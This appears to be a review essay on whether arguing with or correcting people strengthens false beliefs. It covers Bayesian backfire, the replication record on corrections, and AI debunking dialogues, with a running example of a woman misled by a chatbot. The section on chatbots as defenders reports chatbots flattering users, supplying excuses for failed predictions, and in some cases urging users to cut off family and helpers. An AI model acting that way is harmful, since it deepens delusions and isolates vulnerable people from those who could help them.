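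People readily make such excuses. Papakonstantinou, Leong and Lagnado (2024), in *Humans generate auxiliary hypotheses to resolve conflicts in observational data*, gave 119 people short reports followed by facts that clashed with them. One report was a psychologist's sketch of a tidy-minded student with little sympathy for others. Participants then learned that the student was training to teach disabled children. The instructions had warned that the tests behind the sketch were of uncertain validity, so participants could have said that the sketch was wrong. Across three scenarios, participants blamed the original report in only 37 percent of answers. In 52 percent, they added something to reconcile the report with the new facts, such as a difficult childhood that had made the student want to help children.

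The subject made a large difference. Only 8 percent blamed the report in the personality scenario, but 60 percent did in one about the physical world, which is closer to predicting earthquakes. But the participants had read the report a minute earlier and had no stake in it, whereas Marta has worked on her formula for three months.

### Treating the attack as support

Some side-assumptions protect a belief from objections and also make those objections strengthen it. If Marta comes to think that critics attack the formula because it is true, she will take an objection as evidence for it.

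Suppose the chatbot has persuaded her that experts protect their careers and that Tom merely repeats what they say. Her trust in him is now only 20 percent. She still expects a fair critic to reject 5 percent of true theories and 95 percent of false ones. But she thinks unfair critics attack a true theory 95 percent of the time, because it threatens them, and a false one only 50 percent of the time, because they can afford to ignore it. The chance that Tom rejects the formula is then:

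- if it is true: 0.20 × 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.77
- if it is false: 0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.59

His rejection is likelier if she is right, so it raises her belief from 90 to 92 percent. This is a true backfire effect, and it follows from Bayes' rule. The general condition comes from the same rule:

new odds = old odds × (chance of rejection if the belief is true) / (chance of rejection if it is false)

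A rejection strengthens a belief only when the person thinks rejection is more likely if the belief is true than if it is false. For that, the person must both have little trust in the critic and expect critics to single out true ideas. If Marta had the same suspicions about unfair critics but 60 percent trust in Tom, her belief would fall to 83 percent. In this example, her belief would rise only if her trust in him were below one in three.

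Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, used this kind of reasoning to reinterpret well-known experiments. In one from 1975, the psychologist C. Daniel Batson had people read a story about church leaders covering up evidence that Jesus was not the son of God. Less religious readers became less certain of their Christian beliefs, and more religious readers became more certain. Batson suspected that the believers were reacting defensively to a threat. Jern and colleagues point out that many Christians expect others to challenge their faith, so a challenge fits what they believe. In their illustrative example, a believer's confidence rises from 82 to 87 percent and a skeptic's falls from 18 to 14. They claim only that Batson's results don't rule out this explanation, not that his readers reasoned this way.

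Jern and colleagues also tested whether people update as their theory predicts. They showed 417 people a chart of how common four invented diseases were, asked for a diagnosis, and then showed them two contradictory test results. For some, one result indicated a disease that was rare according to the chart, which was a good reason to dismiss that result and become more certain of the original diagnosis. When the researchers also asked which test was more likely to be right, 43 percent of this group became more certain, compared with 22 percent of a control group. So people sometimes become more certain for good reasons, though most of this group did not. The researchers call the support for their theory "qualified".

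If Tom's rejection raises Marta's belief to 92 percent, his agreement has to lower it, in this case to 83, and she may not accept that. If experts attack true ideas, an idea they welcome is more likely to be false. *Rational Polarization* states the general principle that a standard Bayesian's opinion today must match her best estimate of her rational opinion tomorrow, so she can't expect a conversation to make her surer whatever the other person says. The paper argues that people can still polarize predictably and rationally, but only if some of the standard assumptions are dropped.

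So Tom can tell the two apart by asking Marta what reaction from an expert would count against the formula. ChatGPT told Brooks that the security agencies' silence was a good sign, and an enthusiastic reply would surely have been one too. Bayes' rule doesn't justify growing more confident in a belief if every possible response counts in its favor.

### Coming away surer after a good defense

Marta may also feel that she won the argument. In 2002, the psychologists Zakary Tormala and Richard Petty had people argue against messages that contradicted their views. According to *Resistance strategies and attitude certainty in persuasion* (2023), people held much the same attitude whether the message was strong or weak, but those who had argued against a strong one were more certain of their attitude. Telling people that the message was strong was enough to produce this effect. Beating a weak argument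 proves little, and it left certainty unchanged. A strong argument that fails can therefore entrench a belief, although a strong argument is presumably also more likely to succeed.

The 2023 paper adds an experiment with 241 students who favored drug testing for people on welfare. They all read the same three arguments against it, but half expected the strongest arguments available and half the weakest. They then wrote down their thoughts, and everyone received a score of 9 out of 10, supposedly from a computer analysis of what they had written. Some students were told that they had refuted the message very well. In that group, those who thought the arguments were strong rated their certainty at 7.0 on average on a nine-point scale, compared with 6.12 for those who thought they were weak. Attitudes toward drug testing did not differ significantly between the two.

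Other students learned that they had supported their own opinion well, with no mention of refuting anything. Their certainty was about 6.6 whichever label they had seen. So part of the gap in the first group could come from students losing certainty after refuting a weak argument. Every group read a message, so the experiment can't show whether an argument leaves people surer than leaving them alone.

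In related experiments, people who resisted a message but thought they had argued poorly against it became less certain of their attitude and easier to persuade the next time. Even so, practice could entrench Marta's belief without making her more certain, because she would have answers ready for the next critic.

### Feeling pressed

Reactance is the urge to resist that people feel when something threatens their freedom to decide for themselves. *Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* lists it as one of three motives for resisting persuasion, along with reluctance to change and concern about deception. It differs from source discounting because Marta could think Tom honest and well informed and still resist because he is pushing her. According to *Receptive to an authoritative voice?*, the more strongly people perceive an intention to correct them, the more threatened they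 are likely to feel. Brooks's brother made that intention very clear when he told Brooks to snap out of it.

In *Do Counter-Narratives Reduce Support for ISIS?* (2020), Bélanger, Nisa and colleagues randomly assigned 886 American Muslims to read either a neutral text about political systems or a short message against ISIS. The message came from the US government, an imam or an ISIS defector, and made a social, political or religious case. On average, the messages slightly reduced support for ISIS, but support rose among people with a high "need for closure", meaning a desire for firm answers and a dislike of ambiguity. The researchers had predicted this because earlier research had found such people more drawn to radical groups, and they expected these people to resent a challenge to their certainties.

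The result shows how a small average benefit can hide harm to the people who matter most. It is weaker evidence for reactance, because the study measured need for closure, religion and support for ISIS, but not whether anyone felt pressured. It also measured need for closure with only two questions, one of them about whether people enjoy a clear and structured way of life. Participants rated their support for ISIS at 3 out of 7 on average, which is surprisingly high for an online panel in which half reported a postgraduate degree, so some may not have answered carefully.

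### Shame and identity

If Marta gave up the tide formula, she would also have to stop seeing herself as someone who noticed what the professionals missed. She would have to accept that she was fooled by a machine for three months and that Tom was right.

*Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias* describes experiments in which people who had announced an opinion publicly held it more strongly after hearing contrary evidence, while those who had kept it private did not. By this account, Brooks was in a worse position than Marta, since he had written to cryptographers and the police about his theory, while she has mainly told her family. Insulting language could also push people further from the speaker's position, so a relative who calls the belief crazy may make either of them hold it more firmly.

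It is harder to show that people fail to update because they are protecting their self-image. Gershman describes a study in which people received feedback about how their intelligence and looks compared with other participants'. They gave good news its full weight but discounted bad news, and those who expected to rank near the bottom were willing to pay not to find out. Wounded pride could explain this behavior, but so could source discounting. Gershman notes that people who think well of themselves have a reason to doubt unflattering feedback, and may decide, for example, that the judge is unusually harsh.

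Shame may also affect what people admit more than what they believe. Brooks felt deep shame after his belief collapsed, but that doesn't show that fear of shame had kept him believing.

### The chatbot as a defender on call

Marta can type Tom's objections into the chat that evening and have an answer to each within seconds, while a believer without a chatbot has to answer them alone or wait to talk to someone who agrees. Getting these answers is one way an argument can leave her belief stronger, and the answers can also contribute to the other ways.

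A chatbot can provide the side-assumptions. In one example from Moore and colleagues' coding guide, a chatbot assures a user that a failed first run did not mean the idea was wrong, only that they were still in "Phase 1 of physical verification". A person might be embarrassed to offer that excuse, or might not think of it. The chatbot can also tell Marta that she handled Tom's objections brilliantly. This praise resembles the fake computer score indicating that students had refuted a message.

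The chatbot can also lower a user's trust in critics by setting itself apart from them. In 17 of the 19 chat logs, Moore and colleagues' classifier flagged at least five messages in which the chatbot claimed to understand or support the user in a way that others did not. In some reported cases, chatbots encouraged users to cut off other people. Chandra and colleagues recount that a man named Torres, who believed he was trapped in a false universe, cut ties with his family on a chatbot's advice. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) lists a person with bipolar disorder who went to hospital with psychosis after a chatbot encouraged them to cut off helpers. Once a user has cut off contact, even a critic they trust can't reach them. These cases come mostly from press reports, and they do not show how sure anyone was before and after an argument.

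An objection followed by a rebuttal may leave a person surer than before. In a 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read one study suggesting that it deters crime and one suggesting that it doesn't. Both groups ended up more convinced of their original view. Jern and colleagues show how this could be rational. A supporter might be 80 percent sure that the death penalty deters crime, but think that most experts disagree and that their bias affects their studies. A favorable study, which appeared despite that bias, would then move her more than an unfavorable one, which she can attribute to it. With the paper's illustrative numbers, the unfavorable study alone lowers her confidence to 67 percent, and the favorable one then raises it to 88.

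Tom's objection and the chatbot's reply come in the same order, but the two cases are only loosely parallel. The favorable study impresses the supporter because she thinks the researchers lean the other way. Praise from a chatbot that agrees with everything should impress Marta much less, unless she thinks the chatbot is a neutral expert. The supporter ended above where she started, but the criticism still did some good, because she would have reached 93 percent if she had read only the favorable study.

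A chatbot doesn't always defend the belief, either. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared two older OpenAI models in conversations with delusional content. One research assistant described a GPT-4o conversation as full of reinforcement and escalation, with nothing protective in it. GPT-5 sometimes calmed the conversation, but another research assistant noted a reply that redirected the user and reinforced the delusion in the same sentence. If Marta's chatbot concedes Tom's point, she hears it from the source she trusts most.

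### What each route predicts

These routes can operate together, so a single conversation will rarely show which of them strengthened the belief. Experiments can separate them by varying who argues against the belief, how hard they push, or what happens afterward.

| Route | What should happen to the belief | What should change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Source discounting | It falls, but less each time the same critic repeats the objection | An independent critic whom the person trusts lowers it further |
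| Protective side-assumptions | It falls slightly or stays put, and does not rise | A test whose conditions the person accepted in advance lowers it sharply |
| Attack treated as support | It rises if the person distrusts the critic and expects critics to target true ideas | More trust in the critic removes the rise, and a critic's agreement lowers the belief |
| Practice and successful defense | Certainty rises after the person beats an argument that seemed strong, and the next challenge has less effect | A weak argument adds no certainty, and a defense that the person thinks went badly reduces it |
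| Reactance | It holds or rises when the person feels pressed | The same evidence without the pressure lowers it |
| Shame and identity | The person defends it more firmly after announcing it publicly or hearing an insult | A private way to back down brings a larger fall |
| Chatbot as defender | It falls after the argument and recovers when the person returns to the chat | The fall lasts if the person stays away or the chatbot supports the correction |

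## Whether corrections backfire: the replication record

For about twenty years, researchers have tested whether correcting a false claim can make people believe it more. Some early results suggested that it sometimes does. Later, much larger experiments have mostly failed to find this effect, and some of the apparent backfire seems to have been error in measuring belief.

### The experiment on weapons in Iraq

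The best-known backfire result comes from an experiment in the fall of 2005. Nyhan and Reifler (2010), in *When Corrections Fail*, gave 130 students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest a mock news story attributed to the Associated Press. In it, President George W. Bush defended the Iraq war at a campaign stop, citing a real risk that Saddam Hussein would have passed weapons to terrorists. A reader could easily take this to mean that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. For some randomly chosen students, the story then described the Duelfer Report, which documented that Iraq had no stockpiles or active weapons program just before the invasion.

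The students then rated their agreement with a single statement on a five-point scale. The statement was that Iraq had such weapons and an active program right before the invasion, but that Saddam had hidden or destroyed the weapons. Among conservatives, 32 percent of those who had not seen the correction agreed, compared with 64 percent of those who had. Among the other students, 22 percent agreed without the correction and 13 percent agreed with it.

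Nyhan and Reifler called the rise among conservatives a "backfire effect". They doubted that distrust of the media could explain it, because people who distrust a source should ignore it, not move the other way. They thought conservatives had argued against the correction in their heads and ended up with more reasons for their view than they started with.

Only 33 of the students were conservatives, so the doubling amounts to about four people answering differently. Nyhan and Reifler had hypothesized that backfire would appear in the group most sympathetic to the claim, which makes the result more credible than if they had found it by searching through subgroups. But when they ran a modified version the following spring, in a second round with 197 students, the correction made conservatives more likely to believe that Iraq had not had the weapons. Whether the story came from The New York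 Times or Fox News made no detectable difference.

Nyhan and Reifler offered several explanations for the reversal. Conservatives might have cared less about the war by 2006, or followed the Bush administration as it moved away from weapons as the reason for invading. The simpler question in the second version might also have made a difference. Any of these could be right, but a reversal is also unsurprising if the first result was partly luck. They reported more than one instance of backfire across their experiments, so their case did not depend on the weapons story alone.

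### Larger tests

The political scientists Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter looked for the effect on a much larger scale in *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2016; published in a journal in 2019). According to Reason magazine's *Facts Matter After All*, they tested corrections of 52 false statements on more than 10,000 people. They chose political issues on which backfire seemed most likely. The psychology blog Mind Hacks, in *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018), reports that corrections significantly improved accuracy on 85 percent of issues among liberals, 96 percent among moderates and 83 percent among conservatives. None of the issues produced a backfire effect.

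Haglin (2017), in *The Limitations of the Backfire Effect*, repeated another of Nyhan and Reifler's experiments. In a nationally representative US survey, Nyhan and Reifler (2015) had corrected the myth that the flu vaccine can give people the flu. Belief in the myth fell, but the correction backfired on intentions, making people who were very worried about side effects less willing to get vaccinated. Haglin used the same correction within a larger survey about flu vaccines and found no backfire.

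Swire, Berinsky and colleagues (2017), in *Processing political misinformation*, found no backfire in two experiments, even though the political claims they tested touched on people's loyalties. Belief in the claims stayed below its starting level after the explanations. Nyhan himself later coauthored one of the studies that did not find the effect.

### Does repeating a myth spread it?

A second theory attributes backfire to familiarity rather than to politics or pride. Correcting a claim usually means repeating it, as in "the vaccine will not alter your DNA", and people are more inclined to believe things they have heard before (the illusory truth effect). If someone forgets the "not" but still finds the claim familiar, the correction could leave them believing it more. The evidence most often cited for this is an unpublished study in which people who read a "myths versus facts" leaflet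 about vaccines ended up viewing vaccines less favorably than people who never saw the leaflet.

A correction should be most likely to backfire when the claim is new to the audience, because it then adds the most familiarity. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick (2020) tested this case in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* and found a small backfire effect after a week in their first experiment. They designed a second experiment to reproduce it. Across the experiments, people who read corrections of unfamiliar claims generally did not believe those claims more than people who had never seen them.

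Ecker and colleagues also repeated a 2017 experiment in which a leaflet of vaccine myths and facts had seemed to backfire. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* (2023) measured beliefs before the leaflet, straight after it and a week later, using several questions for each belief where the original had used one. No version of the material increased misconceptions compared with the control group or with participants' initial beliefs. FORRT's *Misinformation lingers in memory*, an entry in a database of replications, lists the outcome as a failure to replicate.

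*Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* (Prike and colleagues, 2023) tested a possible exception, corrections of claims the reader has not heard. Across three experiments, 1,156 people read invented news stories. In one story, a football club denies that it left out its star player because of a failed drug test, although the reader has heard nothing about a drug test. Such denials did not make readers suspect the false cause, either immediately or a week later. In the third experiment, the researchers chose stories that would make readers doubt the denial. Readers then mentioned the false cause more often in their written answers, but did not endorse it more on rating scales.

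This mixed result needs to be replicated. If it holds up, it would fit the arithmetic for Marta and Tom, in which Tom's rejection raised Marta's belief only when she both distrusted him and saw a motive behind what he said. When a club seems to be hiding something, its denial can be evidence of a failed drug test.

### How measurement error can look like backfire

People don't always give the same answer when asked how strongly they believe something. Suppose 100 people believe a claim at 7 out of 10, and nothing changes their minds. Because the question is vague, each person is equally likely to answer 5, 6, 7, 8 or 9 each time. If researchers ask twice, about 24 of the 100 will give a second answer at least two points higher than their first.

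If a correction lowers everyone's true belief by one point between the two ratings, each person's second answer is equally likely to be 4, 5, 6, 7 or 8.

| Change from first rating to second | Nothing happened | Correction lowered every belief by one point |
|---|---|---|
| Up by two points or more | 24% | 12% |
| Within one point either way | 52% | 48% |
| Down by two points or more | 24% | 40% |

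In the right-hand column, the correction worked on everybody, but 12 percent of people appear to have become more convinced. A researcher who looked only at them might develop a theory of why corrections backfire. Averaging each person's answers to ten similar questions would almost eliminate such large rises, because the errors would mostly cancel out.

A real experiment produced figures close to these. In *The Backfire Effect After Correcting Misinformation Is Strongly Associated With Reliability* (2022), Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues asked people to rate 21 false claims from 0 to 10. Some claims were familiar and important, such as that women earn less than men mainly because employers pay them less for the same job. Others were obscure, such as that the British spread Marmite is primarily made of meat. One of two groups then read a short correction of each claim, and both groups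 rated the claims again three weeks later.

The team counted a rise in belief of two points or more as an apparent backfire. They ignored one-point rises because someone whose belief is at 7.5 might answer 7 the first time and 8 the second. In the first experiment, with 388 people, 24 percent of the uncorrected group showed a backfire on the average claim, compared with 13 percent of the corrected group. In the second, with 532 people, the figures were about 25 and 14 percent. (The paper's text assigns these two figures to the wrong groups, but the direction is clear from its statistics.) Backfires were not significantly more common in the corrected group on any of the 21 claims.

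Some of the increase in the uncorrected group was probably real. Average belief rose slightly over the three weeks, which the researchers attributed to the illusory truth effect, because people had now seen each claim twice.

Swire-Thompson and colleagues then asked why some claims showed more apparent backfire than others. They calculated each claim's test–retest reliability, or how closely the uncorrected group's second ratings matched their first. Corrections seemed to backfire more often on claims with less reliable ratings. The correlation was −0.61 in the first experiment and −0.73 in the second, so reliability accounted for 37 and 53 percent of the variation in apparent backfire between claims.

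How important people considered a claim did not predict backfire, and neither did believing it strongly. In the second experiment, corrections backfired more on claims that people initially believed less. This counts against the idea that corrections backfire when they threaten beliefs people care about, though 21 claims is a small sample for ruling it out. People who have not made up their minds might also give inconsistent answers, and this study could not distinguish that from careless or ambiguous measurement.

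The same problem may well have affected earlier research. In a previous review of 31 studies, Swire-Thompson and two colleagues found that single-question measures accounted for 81 percent of reported backfire effects but only half of all the measures used. Nyhan and Reifler's weapons experiment also used a single question.

As far as Swire-Thompson and colleagues know, researchers have found backfire over political or personal convictions only in subgroups, and the type of subgroup differs from one study to the next. Random errors largely cancel out in the average of a big group, but less so in a small one. If a correction has no effect in any of twenty separate subgroups, there is still about a 40 percent chance that at least one will show a statistically significant rise in belief.

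Tom has a sample of one. If Marta's answer goes from 80 percent to 90, she may just have picked a different number.

### What corrections achieve

Even if corrections rarely backfire, they may not do much good. A prominent meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies, seemed to show that they do very little against misinformation about science. *A meta-analysis of correction effects in science-relevant misinformation* (Chan and Albarracín, 2023) concluded that attempts to debunk such misinformation were "on average, not successful". The estimated average effect was 0.19 standard deviations, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

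Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, traced this result to how the analysis combined two comparisons. Suppose people who have never seen a false claim rate it 3 out of 10, people who have read it rate it 6, and people who have read both the claim and a correction rate it 4.5. The correction lowered belief by 1.5 points (the correction effect), but belief is still 1.5 points higher than it would be without the false claim (the persistence effect). Chan and Albarracín counted persistence as a negative number and averaged it with the correction effect. In this example the average is zero, although the correction removed half of the false claim's effect. If corrected readers rated the claim 5.5, the average would be negative and look like backfire, even though the correction had lowered belief.

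In *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025), Chan and Albarracín defended the combined measure. They wanted to know whether corrections outweigh the effect of misinformation, and only 28 percent of the experiments had measured both effects. They also reported the correction effect by itself, 0.39 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.28 to 0.50). At that size, about 65 percent of people who get no correction believe the claim more strongly than the average person who gets one. The true effect may be smaller, because Chan and Albarracín found signs that researchers tend not to publish studies in which corrections fail.

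The two teams still disagree about the method and about how other researchers have cited the 2023 paper, but they agree that corrections reduce belief in false scientific claims. On these numbers, some of the belief usually remains. In *Meaningless Means #4*, a critique of the same meta-analysis, Simmons (2025) objects to all such averages, which would include both 0.39 and 0.19, partly because they mix in badly designed studies.

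Conspiracy theories seem harder to shift. *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work* (Dolan, 2026) describes Lukasz Stasielowicz's meta-analysis of 56 samples and 27,996 people, which found an average effect of only 0.16 standard deviations. Interventions did better when they checked specific claims, including dates and numbers, and when they offered another explanation for the events. Ridicule and general lessons in skepticism did worse. The effects were slightly larger among people who started with moderate or high belief, whereas we would expect smaller effects in this group if firmer believers were more prone to backfire.

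Stasielowicz is more worried about backfire than most of the researchers above. Some interventions in his data seemed to strengthen conspiracy beliefs, and he warns that a bad intervention can be worse than none. He may be right, particularly since the interventions varied so much. But many of the studies had too few participants to detect small effects reliably, and small studies of a weak treatment will sometimes show harm by chance. Someone would have to repeat the apparently harmful interventions to find out.

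### How quickly the effect fades

Most of the studies in Stasielowicz's analysis measured belief only straight after the intervention. Coppock, Gross and colleagues ran eight experiments on fact-checks with 17,629 people during the 2020 US election, and measured belief again later. They originally reported that 66 percent of the initial effect remained after one week and 50 percent after more than two weeks. *Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections* replaces these figures with 49 and 34 percent, and withdraws the claim that the effect was still detectable after more than two weeks. Of the six claims they followed that long, only one still showed a clear effect, which had barely faded. That claim concerned whether Donald Trump had said "Good" about the separation of children from their parents.

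The effect of a correction doesn't always fade. In Swire-Thompson's experiments, belief in the false claims was still much lower three weeks after the corrections. This may be because nobody kept repeating claims such as "Marmite contains meat", whereas politicians and their supporters repeated their claims throughout the campaign.

A relative could easily mistake fading for backfire. If Tom's argument lowers Marta's confidence from 80 percent to 70 and half of the effect fades within a week, she will be back at 75. Tom will see her confidence rise after the argument, although she is still less sure than she was before it. A chatbot that keeps repeating the belief might make the effect fade faster, but these studies did not test that.

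### When Prophecy Fails

These experiments may have missed the people for whom disproof does harden belief, because few people are deeply committed to their beliefs about Marmite. The classic evidence about committed believers is *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter.

The book follows Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed that aliens sent her messages by guiding her hand as she wrote. According to the messages, a great flood would strike on December 21, 1954, and flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand. One follower, the physician Charles Laughead, lost his job for promoting her teachings. The three psychologists and their paid observers posed as believers to join the group.

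No saucers came and there was no flood. Early on the 21st, Martin received a new message saying her group had spread so much light that the flood had been called off. According to the book, the believers had done little recruiting before, but now they were more convinced than ever and contacted the press. Festinger explained this with his theory of cognitive dissonance. He argued that people who have given up a great deal for a belief find it painful to admit it was false, and that winning converts helps them feel they were right.

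Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, used newly unsealed papers from Festinger's archive to argue that the central claims of *When Prophecy Fails* are false and that its authors knew it. In April 1954, eight months before the predicted flood, Martin was already reporting messages that told her to spread the news. A magazine published Laughead's letters about the prophecy that fall. The researchers' own notes from shortly before December 21 describe "a great deal of proselytizing". After the prophecy failed, Kelly writes, Martin recanted, the group broke up and the recruiting ended.

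Kelly also shows how much the observers influenced the group. Members called Riecken "Brother Henry" and treated him as spiritually important. When the aliens failed to arrive, he mocked Martin's first attempt to explain it and walked out. Laughead followed him outside, where Riecken said he was struggling with his own faith and asked for help. Laughead answered at length that he could not let himself doubt, which Riecken took as confirmation of Festinger's theory. Riecken then went back inside and announced that his doubts were gone. Martin brightened up and wrote the message about the canceled flood.

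The evidence about Riecken is damaging because so much of it comes from the researchers' own notes. Kelly's claim that the belief dissolved is harder to assess. People can give up a predicted date and still believe in the aliens, and Kelly acknowledges that some of Martin's followers remained in the same UFO and New Age circles. None of the book's three authors is alive to reply. The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* reports that not everyone thinks Kelly's work overturns the older view of the case.

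Scholars of religion have also concluded from other cases that groups often survive a failed prophecy. Kelly objects that surviving groups are easier to find and study than those that collapsed, and that two influential reviews counted Martin's group as a survivor. He also cites four later studies of Pentecostal, Baha'i and Jehovah's Witness groups, in which failed prophecies did not lead to the burst of recruiting that Festinger's theory predicts, and in some cases recruiting declined.

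So the case is poor evidence that disproof by itself hardens a belief. If Kelly's account of that night is right, Martin was in despair until someone she revered told her he believed again. Other people's reassurance may have mattered more than the failed prediction. Brooks got similar reassurance from ChatGPT when the experts did not reply.

### Beliefs that people built themselves

Nearly all the experiments tested brief corrections of public claims, typically a paragraph or so explaining why the claim was wrong. Participants had read the claim in the study or picked it up from the news, rather than developing it over weeks, and they had no chatbot to help them answer the correction. Most were students or members of online panels. Swire-Thompson and colleagues note that neither they nor most of the studies reporting backfire sought out extreme conspiracy believers.

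An older meta-analysis gives some reason to think that beliefs are harder to correct when people helped build them. *Debunking* (Chan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) combined results from 6,878 people and found that corrections had large effects overall. But they worked less well, and the misinformation persisted more, when people had come up with reasons to support it themselves. This fits the firefighter experiments, in which people who had written an explanation held on to their belief more firmly. So Tom should probably expect a smaller effect on Marta than these averages suggest, which is different from a backfire.

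The experiments also seldom challenged the same belief twice, so they can't detect entrenchment. They usually didn't follow what happened afterward between the participant and the source of the correction, which was typically a stranger or a news story. Debunking dialogues, in which an AI answers a person's own reasons for believing a conspiracy theory, are closer to Marta's situation than a paragraph about Marmite is.

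## What AI debunking experiments show about argument

Thousands of people have taken part in experiments on debunking dialogues, in which an AI argues with one person about that person's own theory, as Tom did at lunch. Unlike Tom, the AI has a good deal of information about almost any subject and no history with the person.

### The 2024 experiments

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, ran two experiments in which GPT-4 Turbo, a model from OpenAI, tried to talk Americans out of conspiracy theories. Each session had five steps:

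1. The participant described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and the evidence that had led them to it.
2. The AI condensed this into a single sentence, and the participant rated their confidence in the sentence from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true).
3. A random draw sent about 60 percent of participants into a conversation about their theory. The rest formed a control group and chatted with the AI about firefighters, the American medical system, or cats and dogs.
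4. For people discussing their theory, the researchers gave the AI the participant's reasons and rating and told it to persuade them that the theory was not supported. The AI answered those reasons, the participant replied, and they continued for three rounds, which took about eight minutes.
5. The participant rated the same sentence again.

The researchers analyzed only people who rated their belief at 50 or above at the start. Among those who discussed their theory, belief fell on average by about 20 percent of the starting rating, so someone who began at 80 would typically end at about 64. Belief barely changed in the control group. The fall was 16.8 points larger than in the control group in the first experiment and 12.3 points larger in the second. In the first experiment, 27 percent of the people who discussed their theory ended below 50, compared with 2 percent of the control group.

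The researchers contacted participants in the first experiment again after ten days and after two months. Average belief had not risen significantly by either date. About 14 percent did not complete the follow-up, but even if all of them had returned to their original ratings, the effect would still have been 12.7 points. The effect of the fact-checks from the 2020 election campaign faded much faster. The AI's effect may have lasted longer because it answered each person's own reasons, whereas everyone who reads a fact-check sees the same paragraph.

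A professional fact-checker examined 128 claims from a sample of the AI's conversations and rated 127 true and one misleading. But Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that an AI can also raise people's belief in a conspiracy theory when told to argue for it, though correcting them afterwards reversed the increase.

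### Errors in the 2024 study

In June 2026 Science, the journal that had published the study, issued an expression of concern, a notice that alerts readers to possible problems while a journal looks into them. According to Meagan Phelan's summary, *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had learned that some of the published numbers were hard to reproduce. They then found that their analysis had not screened out participants exactly as the article described, and that an error in merging code had added stray rows to the public dataset. They sent Science a corrected analysis and reported that its results matched the published ones in direction, statistical significance and approximate size.

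Nyhan, whose experiment on weapons in Iraq did much to start research on backfire, offers some outside support. He told Retraction Watch, for its report *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments at Dartmouth College. Outside support is useful because Costello, Pennycook and Rand co-authored every other debunking study described in this section.

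In September 2026 Costello, Pennycook and Rand released their final corrected data and replacement supplementary materials for the article. The primary analyses now include 2,044 people, down from 2,190 in the original article. The estimated fall in belief is still about 20 percent and still present after two months. The more detailed figures from the 2024 study in this section come from the original article, so the correction may have changed them slightly.

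### When people expect a debate

The 2024 study could not show why belief fell. The AI was polite, patient, well informed and apparently neutral, and any of these qualities might have persuaded people. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tried to separate their effects. In the first experiment, 1,290 people who believed a conspiracy theory each had one of eight versions of a conversation with GPT-4. Most versions changed a single feature of the standard conversation.

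| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief, in points | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 | 8.7 to 13.1 |
| Participants knew the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 | 5.7 to 12.5 |
| Participants expected a debate | 11.9 | 8.0 to 15.7 |
| The AI aimed to inform, without trying to persuade | 11.6 | 7.9 to 15.3 |
| The AI kept its replies short | 13.8 | 9.6 to 18.1 |
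| The AI could not use facts or reasoning | 3.8 | 1.4 to 6.3 |

Belief fell by about as much among people who expected a debate as among those who had the standard conversation. If debate as such entrenched beliefs, it should have fallen less. The experiment could have missed a moderate difference, though, because each comparison had an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of 6 or 7 points, which is more than half of the standard effect. After adjustment for starting belief, the fall in the debate version was plausibly between 3.6 points smaller and 4.9 points larger than in the standard version. Expecting a debate might therefore have reduced the benefit by a third. To backfire on average, it would have had to eliminate the whole benefit, which the data rule out.

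The researchers' "debate" was very mild. They told participants that "you will be debating the AI" about the theory and that each side would try to persuade the other. But the same instructions described the AI as "neutral and non-judgmental", and the AI received the same prompt as in the standard version, which didn't mention a debate. The experiment therefore tested whether people resist good arguments when they expect a contest, but not how they respond to interruptions, sarcasm or an opponent who badly wants to win.

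Marta expected a debate at lunch with Tom, but if she gave in, she would also have to do it in front of her son, who had been telling her for weeks that she was wrong. An anonymous participant could move a slider from 85 to 70 without anyone they knew finding out. So the experiment provides little evidence about shame, or about what happens to trust between two people who know each other. It provides better evidence about reactance, because in two versions participants knew in advance that the AI wanted to change their minds, and the effect was not detectably weaker in either. Argument alone did not entrench most people's beliefs, so on this evidence, the advice never to argue would have to rest on the harm done by a quarrel.

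An average fall in belief can hide people who became more convinced. After the conversation, the researchers asked participants why they had or had not found the AI persuasive. Excluding those who got the version without facts, 1,058 people gave usable answers, of whom 584 had lowered their belief rating and 474 had kept it the same or raised it. Some ratings would have risen through measurement error alone. Still, nearly half of these believers were no less sure after the conversation, so Marta's unchanged belief doesn't mean Tom handled it badly.

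The two versions missing from the table changed how the researchers measured belief, and they made no detectable difference either. In one, participants rated their theory before writing out the evidence for it, and averaged 82.5. In the standard version, they rated it afterward and averaged 80.5. The difference was not significant, and it gives no sign that explaining a belief once makes people surer of it. Tom can probably ask Marta to go through her reasons without doing harm, although the participants explained their belief only once and she has spent two months writing her reasons down.

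### Evidence and rapport

In the version without facts, Costello and colleagues forbade the AI to use counterevidence, alternative explanations or any kind of reasoning, though it could still say that the theory was false. It mostly used stories, analogies and sympathy. In 91 percent of its first messages, it acknowledged the feelings behind the belief and asked the participant to think about the people affected, such as the victims and first responders of 9/11. Belief fell by only 3.8 points, about a third of the standard effect. Some of that drop might have happened without any argument, since belief fell by 1.4 points in a control group in the second experiment that chatted about an unrelated subject.

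This version is close to what a worried relative can say without preparation. Tom can tell Marta that he doesn't believe in the formula, that he understands why it matters to her, and that the family is worried about her. None of that gives her a reason to think the formula is wrong. Brooks's brother doesn't seem to have had much evidence to offer either.

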